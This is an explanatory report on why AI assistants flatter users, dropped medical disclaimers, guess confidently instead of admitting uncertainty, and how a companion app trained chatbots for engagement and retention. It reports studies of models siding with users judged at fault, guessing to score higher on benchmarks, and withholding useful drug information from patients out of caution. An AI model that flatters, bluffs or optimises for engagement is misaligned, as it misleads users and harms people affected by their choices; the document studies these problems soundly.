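Cheng and colleagues first measured how often existing models side with the user. They tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The prompts came from three collections: 3,027 general requests for advice, more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong.

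The researchers chose Reddit posts in which the forum had decided that the poster was at fault. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of these cases. In one post, a person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate, The Decoder reports.

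The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions. On the general questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models' average was 47% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. The rates for these two collections count only answers that explicitly took a side. The typical model did so on 885 of the 3,027 general questions. The pattern held when the researchers counted the remaining answers in other ways.

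They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit disputes and read a single AI reply, which either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants then rated the AI, how right they themselves had been, and whether they should apologize, try to make things better or change something about themselves. The table compares the average ratings people gave after flattering and critical replies.

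| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

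In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, but this did not change how people judged the quarrel. In the second, the flattering version was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain why its users were less inclined to apologize.

The journal *Science* published the final version in March 2026. It has three experiments on users, according to The Decoder, and more than 2,400 participants, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). The main conclusions are the same as in the earlier version.

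The main weakness of the design, at least in the preprint, is that it has no neutral adviser for comparison. The critical version was instructed to disapprove, so the gap between the two groups could come from flattery, criticism or both. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think the critical reply was better in the imagined quarrels. But nobody knows who was right in the real quarrels, and some people who felt they should apologize after talking to the critical version may have had nothing to apologize for.

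*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with neutrality instead. In one of its studies, 1,099 people each had a single discussion with an AI about a conflict. Those who got the flattering version blamed the other person no more than those who got the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that the harsh comparison may have enlarged the earlier effect, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because blaming someone else is different from declining to apologize.

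### Stated intentions and actual choices

A seller earns money when people come back, but Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people said they would. The 13% difference is between average ratings, about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the second experiment, and does not mean that 13% more people would return. The participants were paid to take part, did not have to pay for the assistant or choose between it and a rival, and answered before finding out how following the advice would turn out. Someone who refuses to apologize and loses a friend might blame the assistant and cancel, or might decide that the friend was unreasonable and go back to the assistant for sympathy.

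In a more direct test of what people choose, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and pick one to continue with. Participants chose the flattering version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

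The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants with an AI held 12 conversations about personal matters. Those with the flattering version found it more helpful and were more willing to act on its advice than users of the neutral version, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). About 16% of people with an AI failed to finish, with no significant difference between conditions. Dropout records whether people actually came back, and flattery had no visible advantage there, but this is a poor test of retention because the researchers paid a bonus for finishing.

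More flattery also does not always earn higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be candid, mildly flattering or extremely flattering, and left a fourth without such instructions. They first tested each version against a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. The candid version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the extremely flattering one.

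When 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day week with one of the four versions, those who used the candid version were the least satisfied. They rated it 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the default, and trusted it less. But neither flattering version did significantly better than the default, and conversations with all four lasted about the same number of messages. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement. The candid version may have scored lower because of its tone, in which case a company could raise its ratings without making it less accurate.

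The result may also depend on what researchers ask. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people compared an original model's answers to personal questions with a retrained model's. When asked simply which they liked, the kind of preference a thumbs-up button records, they preferred the original model's answers. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained model's answers more often than before, though not by a clear majority.

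### Flattering advice compared with none

Everyone in the quarrel experiments received an AI's opinion, so those experiments can't show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included people who decided alone in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026, they had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, most with real money at stake. In one, a participant has $3 and chooses how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the sum will double but has a 10% chance of getting lost. Others involve saving, working out a tax bill or forecasting a company's earnings.

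Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, or after chatting for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the gap should grow.

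The ordinary chatbot did flatter users, with 62% of the arguments it raised supporting their leaning, but the gap still shrank. It was 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary) among people who decided alone and 0.81, about a fifth smaller, among those who chatted with the ordinary version. The extra-flattering chatbot, with 77% supporting arguments, left the gap at about 1.00, which is statistically indistinguishable from deciding alone. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

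There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. But on questions with right answers, people were also more accurate after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The simplest explanation is that its slanted advice still contained useful information, including the 38% of arguments that went against the user.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the rest with a model in which users expect flattery and discount it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest. One leans towards $70 and the other towards $30, and the assistant's information supports $50. The assistant shifts its advice by $10 towards each user's view, recommending $60 to the first and $40 to the second. Users who expect this correct for the shift and infer the $50. If they then give their own view and the assistant's equal weight, they choose $60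 and $40, and the gap between them falls from $40 to $20, as it would have with an honest assistant.

Naive users take the advice at face value and settle on $65 and $35, so the gap falls only to $30. If the company increases the shading to $15 while experienced users still correct for $10, their gap falls to $25. Flattery therefore does harm in this model when there is more of it than users expect.

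Consistent with the model, extra flattery weakened the benefit, and people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less. But frequent users may differ in other ways. Correcting for flattery is also easier with a sum of money than with a quarrel, because someone told they were right to miss a sister's wedding has no obvious number to subtract. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage where a person's identity is involved.

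The researchers also tested demand by asking participants after each chat whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and acted on the answer for a random 1% of participants. On average, 65% wanted it again. Extra flattery lowered that share by about 1.5 percentage points, a borderline result, while using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised it by more than 5 points.

This need not contradict what Cheng and colleagues found, because they compared flattery with criticism, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it. Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, the results suggest that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of current assistants and then levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that every one gave more support than opposition, with no upward trend since 2024.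 They suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users want. They did not offer anyone a more candid chatbot, so their experiment cannot show whether one would attract or lose users.

### Why agreement can pay even if users don't value it

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that a company could profit from an assistant that agrees with users even if users got no pleasure from agreement. (This is Xiaoyu Cheng, an economist at Florida State University, not Myra Cheng of Stanford, who led the quarrel experiments.) In their model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is at the things it does best. A user with a different kind of question doesn't know whether the assistant is as reliable there, and the company wants the user to believe that it is. The user sometimes checks an answer, and is more likely to check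 a surprising one.

Suppose a user expects an old car to sell for $10,000, but the assistant's honest estimate is $12,000. The assistant's estimates of car prices are typically off by $2,000, while those of an assistant as good as advertised would typically be off by $1,000. If the user checks the estimate by collecting offers from dealers, a large error will make the assistant seem less likely to be as good as advertised.

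Cheng and Reshidi measure that damage by the fall in the logarithm of the odds that the assistant is as good as advertised. With typical errors of $2,000 and $1,000, checking an honest answer lowers the log odds by an average of ½(4 − 1 − ln 4), or about 0.81, which cuts the odds by more than half. Shading the answer by *s* thousand dollars adds *s*²/2 to the average fall, because the answer then tends to be further from the truth. If the user checks an answer of $11,000, the average fall is therefore about 1.31.

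| | Honest answer, $12,000 | Shaded answer, $11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage from a check | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| Chance of a check if surprise matters | 60% | 20% |
| Expected damage | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Chance of a check if surprise doesn't matter | 40% | 40% |
| Expected damage | 0.32 | 0.52 |

If the user checks all answers equally often, shading an answer toward the user's beliefs only makes the assistant look worse. But if the user checks answers when they are surprising, the shaded answer does little more than half the expected damage of the honest one. The company gains because the user checks the shaded answer less often, even though it is less accurate and the user doesn't care whether the assistant agrees.

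The table leaves out an opposing incentive to exaggerate. A well-informed assistant's answers often differ widely from what users expect, so bold answers make an assistant look knowledgeable. If nobody checked the answers, a weaker assistant would look most like a strong one by exaggerating. Suppose the user's own guesses have a typical error of $3,000. The company would then do best to exaggerate every difference from the user's guess by about 26%, and the assistant would report about $12,530 instead of $12,000. Even if the user checked every answer, the company would still do best to exaggerate by about 6%.

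Flattery outweighs exaggeration for at least some answers if the chance that an answer is checked rises steeply enough with how surprising it is. In the car example, this would happen if the chance rose smoothly from zero for an expected answer, through roughly the rates in the table, to 90% for a very surprising one. Which answers the company would shade depends on where the chance rises most steeply.

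The result depends on strong assumptions. The company decides in advance how its assistant will turn estimates into answers, and cares only about appearing as reliable as advertised. Users know this policy but not whether the assistant meets the advertised standard in their field, and a check reveals the exact truth. A company is unlikely to write down such a policy, but one that keeps whichever version of its assistant brings more users back might arrive at something similar without intending to.

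If all answers were checked equally, the result would no longer hold, but the assistant would exaggerate instead of being honest. Flattery also fades as the assistant's ability in the user's field approaches what the company advertises. It fades too when the assistant knows almost nothing about a subject, because its honest estimates are then close to what the user already thinks, and it has to spread them out to look informed. A company whose income depended on accuracy itself would face a different problem.

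The least secure assumption is that people check surprising answers more often. Cheng and Reshidi have no data on how people check, and in their model a surprising answer is more likely to come from a reliable source. A user who just wants an accurate estimate should therefore check surprising answers less often. Checking them more makes sense if they carry higher stakes, as they would for an employee who will be blamed only for departing from normal practice. If people do check surprising answers more, removing users' approval from training would not remove the incentive to flatter.

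### Whether users notice

Users can discount flattery only if they recognize it, which they can do when it is strong and someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. But Stanford reports that participants in the quarrel experiments rated the flattering and critical versions as equally objective. People may notice that an assistant is nice to them and still think its judgement is fair.

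Wording may be part of the reason, since the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. In a reply that reads more like analysis than praise, the model said the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Some users deliberately test ChatGPT for flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user gave ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas and found that it supported all of them. Others tested it by pretending to be a different person, put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed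 itself when they rephrased a question. After detecting flattery, some told ChatGPT to adopt a more critical persona. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample consists largely of people who had already noticed it and is weak evidence of how many users do.

Noticing flattery may not stop it from working, either. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people enjoyed a computer's flattery, and rated the computer more highly for it, even when they recognized that it was insincere. Some of the Reddit users, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a person can seek comfort from an assistant and advice elsewhere.

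### Whether competition would help

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and use their products. Conlon and Schwardmann find no sign that the market is pushing companies towards more sycophancy. Both may be right if approval levels off at about the amount of agreement that assistants already show, because a company would then gain nothing by adding more and would risk losing users by offering less.

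Competition could plausibly improve matters anyway. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants cared more about getting the newer model than about how much it flattered them. The Reddit users who put one question to several assistants were comparing products, which helps competition work. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 45% of people picked the neutral or the challenging version, so a company selling candid advice would have a large potential market, and it might do better still if it could make the advice polite.

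But being able to choose between assistants helps only people who choose a candid one, and those who most need to hear that they are wrong may be the least likely to choose it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who know how to discount flattery have little reason to pay to remove it, because they already get the same information from a flattering assistant. Naive users would benefit from switching but don't know it. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, competition is part of the problem, because companies want to look reliable to attract users, who go to whichever assistant they believe is best.

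If a flattering assistant talks someone out of an apology they owe a friend, the friend is also harmed. Because the friend is not the customer and can't respond by cancelling a subscription, this is an externality that would remain even if users were better informed.

On this evidence, competition probably limits flattery to about its present level and penalises companies for mistakes that users discover for themselves. It seems unlikely to make advice on personal disputes much more candid. A company could test this by giving a random group of subscribers a candid but courteous assistant for a year and comparing their renewals with everyone else's. It would learn whether candour drives customers away, but it could not tell from its records whether users had apologised to their friends.

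## Missing medical warnings and confident guesses

Flattery can make people too sure of themselves, and they can also be too sure of the assistant. A disclaimer that it is not a doctor or an admission that it doesn't know might correct that, but either could reduce use of the seller's product. In the earlier example of the overtrusting user, a warning that brought the person's belief down to the true 90% would cut the tasks they hand over from about 80 to 56. Medical disclaimers became much rarer between 2022 and 2025, and at least one leading model still guesses at most of the questions it can't answer. It is harder to establish whether money explains either fact.

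### Disclaimers from 2022 to 2025

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They drew the questions from common internet searches about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also showed 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images to models that accept pictures, with prompts such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

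The researchers submitted every item three times between February and April 2025. They counted a disclaimer only when the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

| Year of the models' release | Models tested on questions | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
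| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

These averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models averaged about 1.3%, if all nine count equally. Most models had therefore almost stopped giving disclaimers by 2024. Disclaimers were also rare on some subjects where a mistake can quickly do harm. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medicines.

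Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The later figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in 2025, gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. If that year's four models are weighted equally, the average is about 10%, roughly half the 2023 rate.

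The study used the companies' APIs, which developers use to connect to a model, so it would have missed any warning that a consumer app displays around the answer. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) noted that the industry keeps reminding users not to trust every fact a chatbot gives them.

Results also vary widely with the definition and the task. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted referrals to a doctor as well as disclaimers, and found some caution in 99% of answers. Definitions can't explain all of the variation, because the same model evidently shows caution at different rates on different tasks. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o gave explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers, though versions of the same model had almost stopped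 giving them on Sharma's mammograms. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a health disclaimer in every written answer about back pain, but in none of their answers about images.

### Newer models

The largest recent audit covers mental health. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 short case descriptions, such as a person who has been depressed for four months. Each had three versions, told by a clinician, a relative, and the person themselves. They asked 41 models what they would recommend and collected 35,055 answers. Another model coded the answers, and human coders checked a sample.

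Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise, but 85% recommended consulting a professional. In the checked sample, human coders found this recommendation in 74% of answers, while the model found it in 85%. Relatives and patients got the recommendation 95% of the time, and clinicians 66%.

The decline has not simply continued towards zero. When patients described themselves, xAI's Grok 4.6 gave disclaimers in 40% of its answers, although Grok 3 had given none in Sharma's test. The two studies asked different questions, so this may not be a reversal. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91%. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern by company or generation.

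### Why disclaimers became rarer

Sharma and colleagues could not see how the companies trained their models, so they could not determine the cause. One possible cause is better accuracy, since among the models that read images, those that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But anything else that changed as models improved could produce the same correlation. GPT-4o offers a more direct test because OpenAI released several versions of it within a few months. Its disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. A drop that steep looks more like the result of a change in training than of a gradual improvement at reading mammograms.

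Disclaimers may also be missing because they annoy users. A nurse who asks an assistant twenty questions a day doesn't need a reminder each time that it isn't a doctor, and Flathers and colleagues found that disclaimers were less common in answers to clinicians (6%) than to everyone else (14%). But neither study measured how users reacted to disclaimers.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how models trained on those ratings learn the same preference. As with the warmer answer that 55 of every 100 users prefer, training could turn a slight dislike of disclaimers into their removal from almost every answer, unless another signal rewarded including them.

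A company might also have dropped disclaimers deliberately to encourage use. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models may prioritise fluency and engagement, but they have no evidence about any company's intentions. The frequent referrals count somewhat against this explanation, since a company trying to maximise reliance probably wouldn't want its model to refer 95% of laypeople to a professional. The differences between models from the same company also count somewhat against it. Alibaba sells both Qwen 3.5 Plus, which included disclaimers in 91% of its answers to patients, and Qwen 3.8 Max, which included them in 4%.

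Preference training is the explanation that best fits how quickly GPT-4o's medical disclaimers declined. A commercial motive is still possible, because companies decide what to reward, and a company that noticed its disclaimers disappearing could have rewarded them again.

### The case against warning everyone

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than including it every time, because users can't work out which answers to doubt if they all carry the same warning.

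Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. As in the earlier example, an uncaught error costs $100 and a check costs $4. If every answer carries a warning and the user checks them all, the user spends $400 and avoids $1,000 of losses, a net gain of $600. If the user has stopped reading the warnings, the gain is zero. Now suppose the assistant flags only 20 answers, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The user spends $80 on checks and avoids $800 of losses, a net gain of $720. Each unflagged answer then has an expected loss of only $2.50, less than the $4 check, so the user is right not to check it.

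Disclaimers help users decide which answers to check only if they appear more often on answers that are wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye cases and found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and how often its answers were potentially harmful. A user who relied on those disclaimers to decide what to check would have checked potentially harmful answers about as often as the others.

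Critics of disclaimers tend to be too certain about how quickly people learn to ignore warnings. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, an experiment on medical advice from these assistants, called for long-term studies of how reactions to warnings change.

Caution can also keep useful information from people. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked an open question about what to do, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, models mentioned it 79% of the time. Someone who doesn't know a drug exists is unlikely to ask about it or raise it with a doctor.

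The same audit found more useful warnings in answers about generalized anxiety. Of the 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence, 539 warned of dependence, set a time limit or advised against starting with it. Such warnings give the reader a reason to hesitate over a particular drug, unlike a general statement that the model isn't a doctor.

### Why models guess

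A model could also warn users by declining to answer when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so often guess instead. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement that a model presents confidently.

Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

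Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly without guessing, and on each of the other 40 its best guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. Guessing on all 40 adds, on average, 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

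| Scoring rule | Model that declines when unsure | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 60 | 70 |
| The same, minus 1 for a wrong answer | 60 | 40 |
| The same, minus 3 for a wrong answer | 60 | −20 |

More generally, if a guess has probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary tests state the penalty in their instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

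OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but about 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

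In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then declined the question if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives shares of all 4,326 questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

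| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The remedy removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that judged it by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the remedy improved all four models' scores, whether or not the rule penalised errors. It also adds a direct cost by calling the model three times for each question. A company selling flat subscriptions would have to absorb that cost, while under metered pricing the customer would probably pay it.

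### Other explanations

Test scores probably do not fully explain the guessing. Kalai and colleagues told the four models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. Without the remedy, all four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question. Stating the penalty made them more careful, but they remained overconfident.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses the scoring argument alongside two others. One attributes errors to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. Changing public tests would not remove that source of error. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the proof counts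 "I don't know" as a failure to match the truth even though it isn't a false statement.

Public leaderboards may reward guessing, but companies choose whether to train for them. GPT-5-thinking-mini shows that OpenAI could accept slightly lower accuracy for far fewer errors. Axios reported in June 2025 that AI makers could do more to limit fabrication but were putting speed and scale first. By that account, guessing is driven more by competition between companies, which includes competing on these tests, than by the tests themselves.

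### Differences between companies

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's October 2026 revision, defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate is easy to misread because it excludes questions the model answered correctly.

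A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it answers very few questions correctly. A model that declines 99 of 100 questions and gets the other one wrong has a rate of 1%, while one that gets 95 right and guesses wrongly on the other five has a rate of 100%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

The rate varies widely among the leading models. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, while the published scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 imply a rate of about 69%. Fable answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. By the same arithmetic, Carbon got about 59% right and less than 5% wrong. Fable answered more questions correctly, but users had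 more reason to trust a definite answer from Carbon, since about 93% of those were right, compared with 76% of Fable's. On accuracy alone, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the newer Claude Fable 5.2 first in November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

These figures are evidence against the idea that a company's business model alone determines how much its AI models guess. Google earns most of its money from advertising, which rewards frequent use, yet its models guess least. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which might be expected to punish errors, but Claude Fable 5.1 guesses far more often than either of Google's models. Guessing rates can also change much faster than business models do. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Google's rate dropped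 by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test is a limited guide to consumer products, since an assistant that searches the web can look up many facts that its model can't supply on its own.

Scoring has begun to change as well. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in 2025, it argued that grading without penalties encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. Its main index of model intelligence now weights accuracy on the test at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. On those weights, Gemini 4 Carbon would earn about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4. Restraint therefore improves a model's score, but not by much, because other tests make up the remaining 85% of the index.

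### Whether "I don't know" would drive users away

People pay an assistant for answers, which gives companies a commercial reason to let it guess. A refusal disappoints users immediately, and they can ask a rival assistant the same question. If the rival guesses, they may conclude that it knows more. Reducing guessing is therefore riskier for a company that does it alone than for one whose competitors all do the same.

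The size of this risk depends on how often an assistant would have to decline. Few people would pay for an assistant that turned down half their requests. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of SimpleQA questions, but SimpleQA tests obscure facts, such as the years in which a particular Mexican politician was vice president. Much ordinary use is drafting, explaining and planning, where a model can help without recalling a rare fact.

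Suppose a subscriber asks 40 questions a month, the model is unsure about two of them, and its guesses are right a quarter of the time. Over two months, declining to guess would replace one right answer and three wrong ones with four refusals. The refusals probably help the seller if the subscriber would have noticed all three errors. If the subscriber would have noticed none, the refusals replace what would have looked like four good answers, and the seller gains nothing in return.

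There is little direct evidence on which case is more common. The low ratings that Naveed and Fain's candid assistant received are weak evidence about refusals, since it differed in other ways. OpenAI released GPT-5 with models that declined more often, and the complaints that led it to restore GPT-4o were about a cold manner. Google has also released models that seldom guess. These releases show that large companies will accept more refusals, at least on hard factual questions, but they don't show how the refusals affected subscription renewals.

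A business that uses an assistant to answer its customers may prefer refusals to guesses, because an employee can handle an unanswered question, but the business may have to pay for a wrong answer. Consumers could also come to value refusals if they noticed that the remaining answers were more reliable. Noticing this takes time, so a one-week A/B test would record the disappointment caused by each refusal but miss most of the benefit.

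## Companion chatbots and retention

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai sell conversation with a simulated friend, partner or fictional character. Someone who asks an assistant about a rash wants the conversation to end with an answer, but a conversation with a companion often has no answer to check. Longer conversations may give users more of what they came for, or they may keep people talking who would rather leave, and the number of messages can be the same in both cases.

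*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertisements when the researchers examined them. Scientific American puts typical fees at $10 to $20 a month and reports that Replika charges for some kinds of relationship, including partner and spouse. A user who grows attached to a chatbot therefore has a reason to subscribe and to keep paying. De Freitas and colleagues note that many of these apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many users over time.

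Companionship is still a minority use of chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

### How Chai trained for engagement

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues openly stated Chai Research's aim of building chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often.

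The researchers trained GPT-J, a freely available language model, further on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They also trained a much smaller model, called a reward model, to predict whether the latest reply in a conversation would engage the user. They took the labels for this training from users' behavior, so nobody had to grade replies by hand. One label recorded whether the user sent more messages, and another recorded whether the user pressed a button asking for a different reply.

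When a user sent a message, GPT-J wrote four possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Suppose a user complains about a bad day at work. Two of the possible replies offer sympathy, one changes the subject, and one asks what the boss said. If earlier users were more likely to respond to questions than to sympathy, the app sends the question. Over millions of messages, the chatbot would ask more questions, even though nobody had decided that it should and GPT-J had not changed.

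Chai tested three versions of the reward model for 30 days on separate groups of new users. The table compares each with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | 23.6% higher | 12.1% higher |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | 3.6% higher | 24.7% higher |
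| Both | 16.8% higher | 30.3% higher |

These changes are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users had come back on day 30 without the reward model, about 130 would have with the best version. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third versions may have brought people back equally well.

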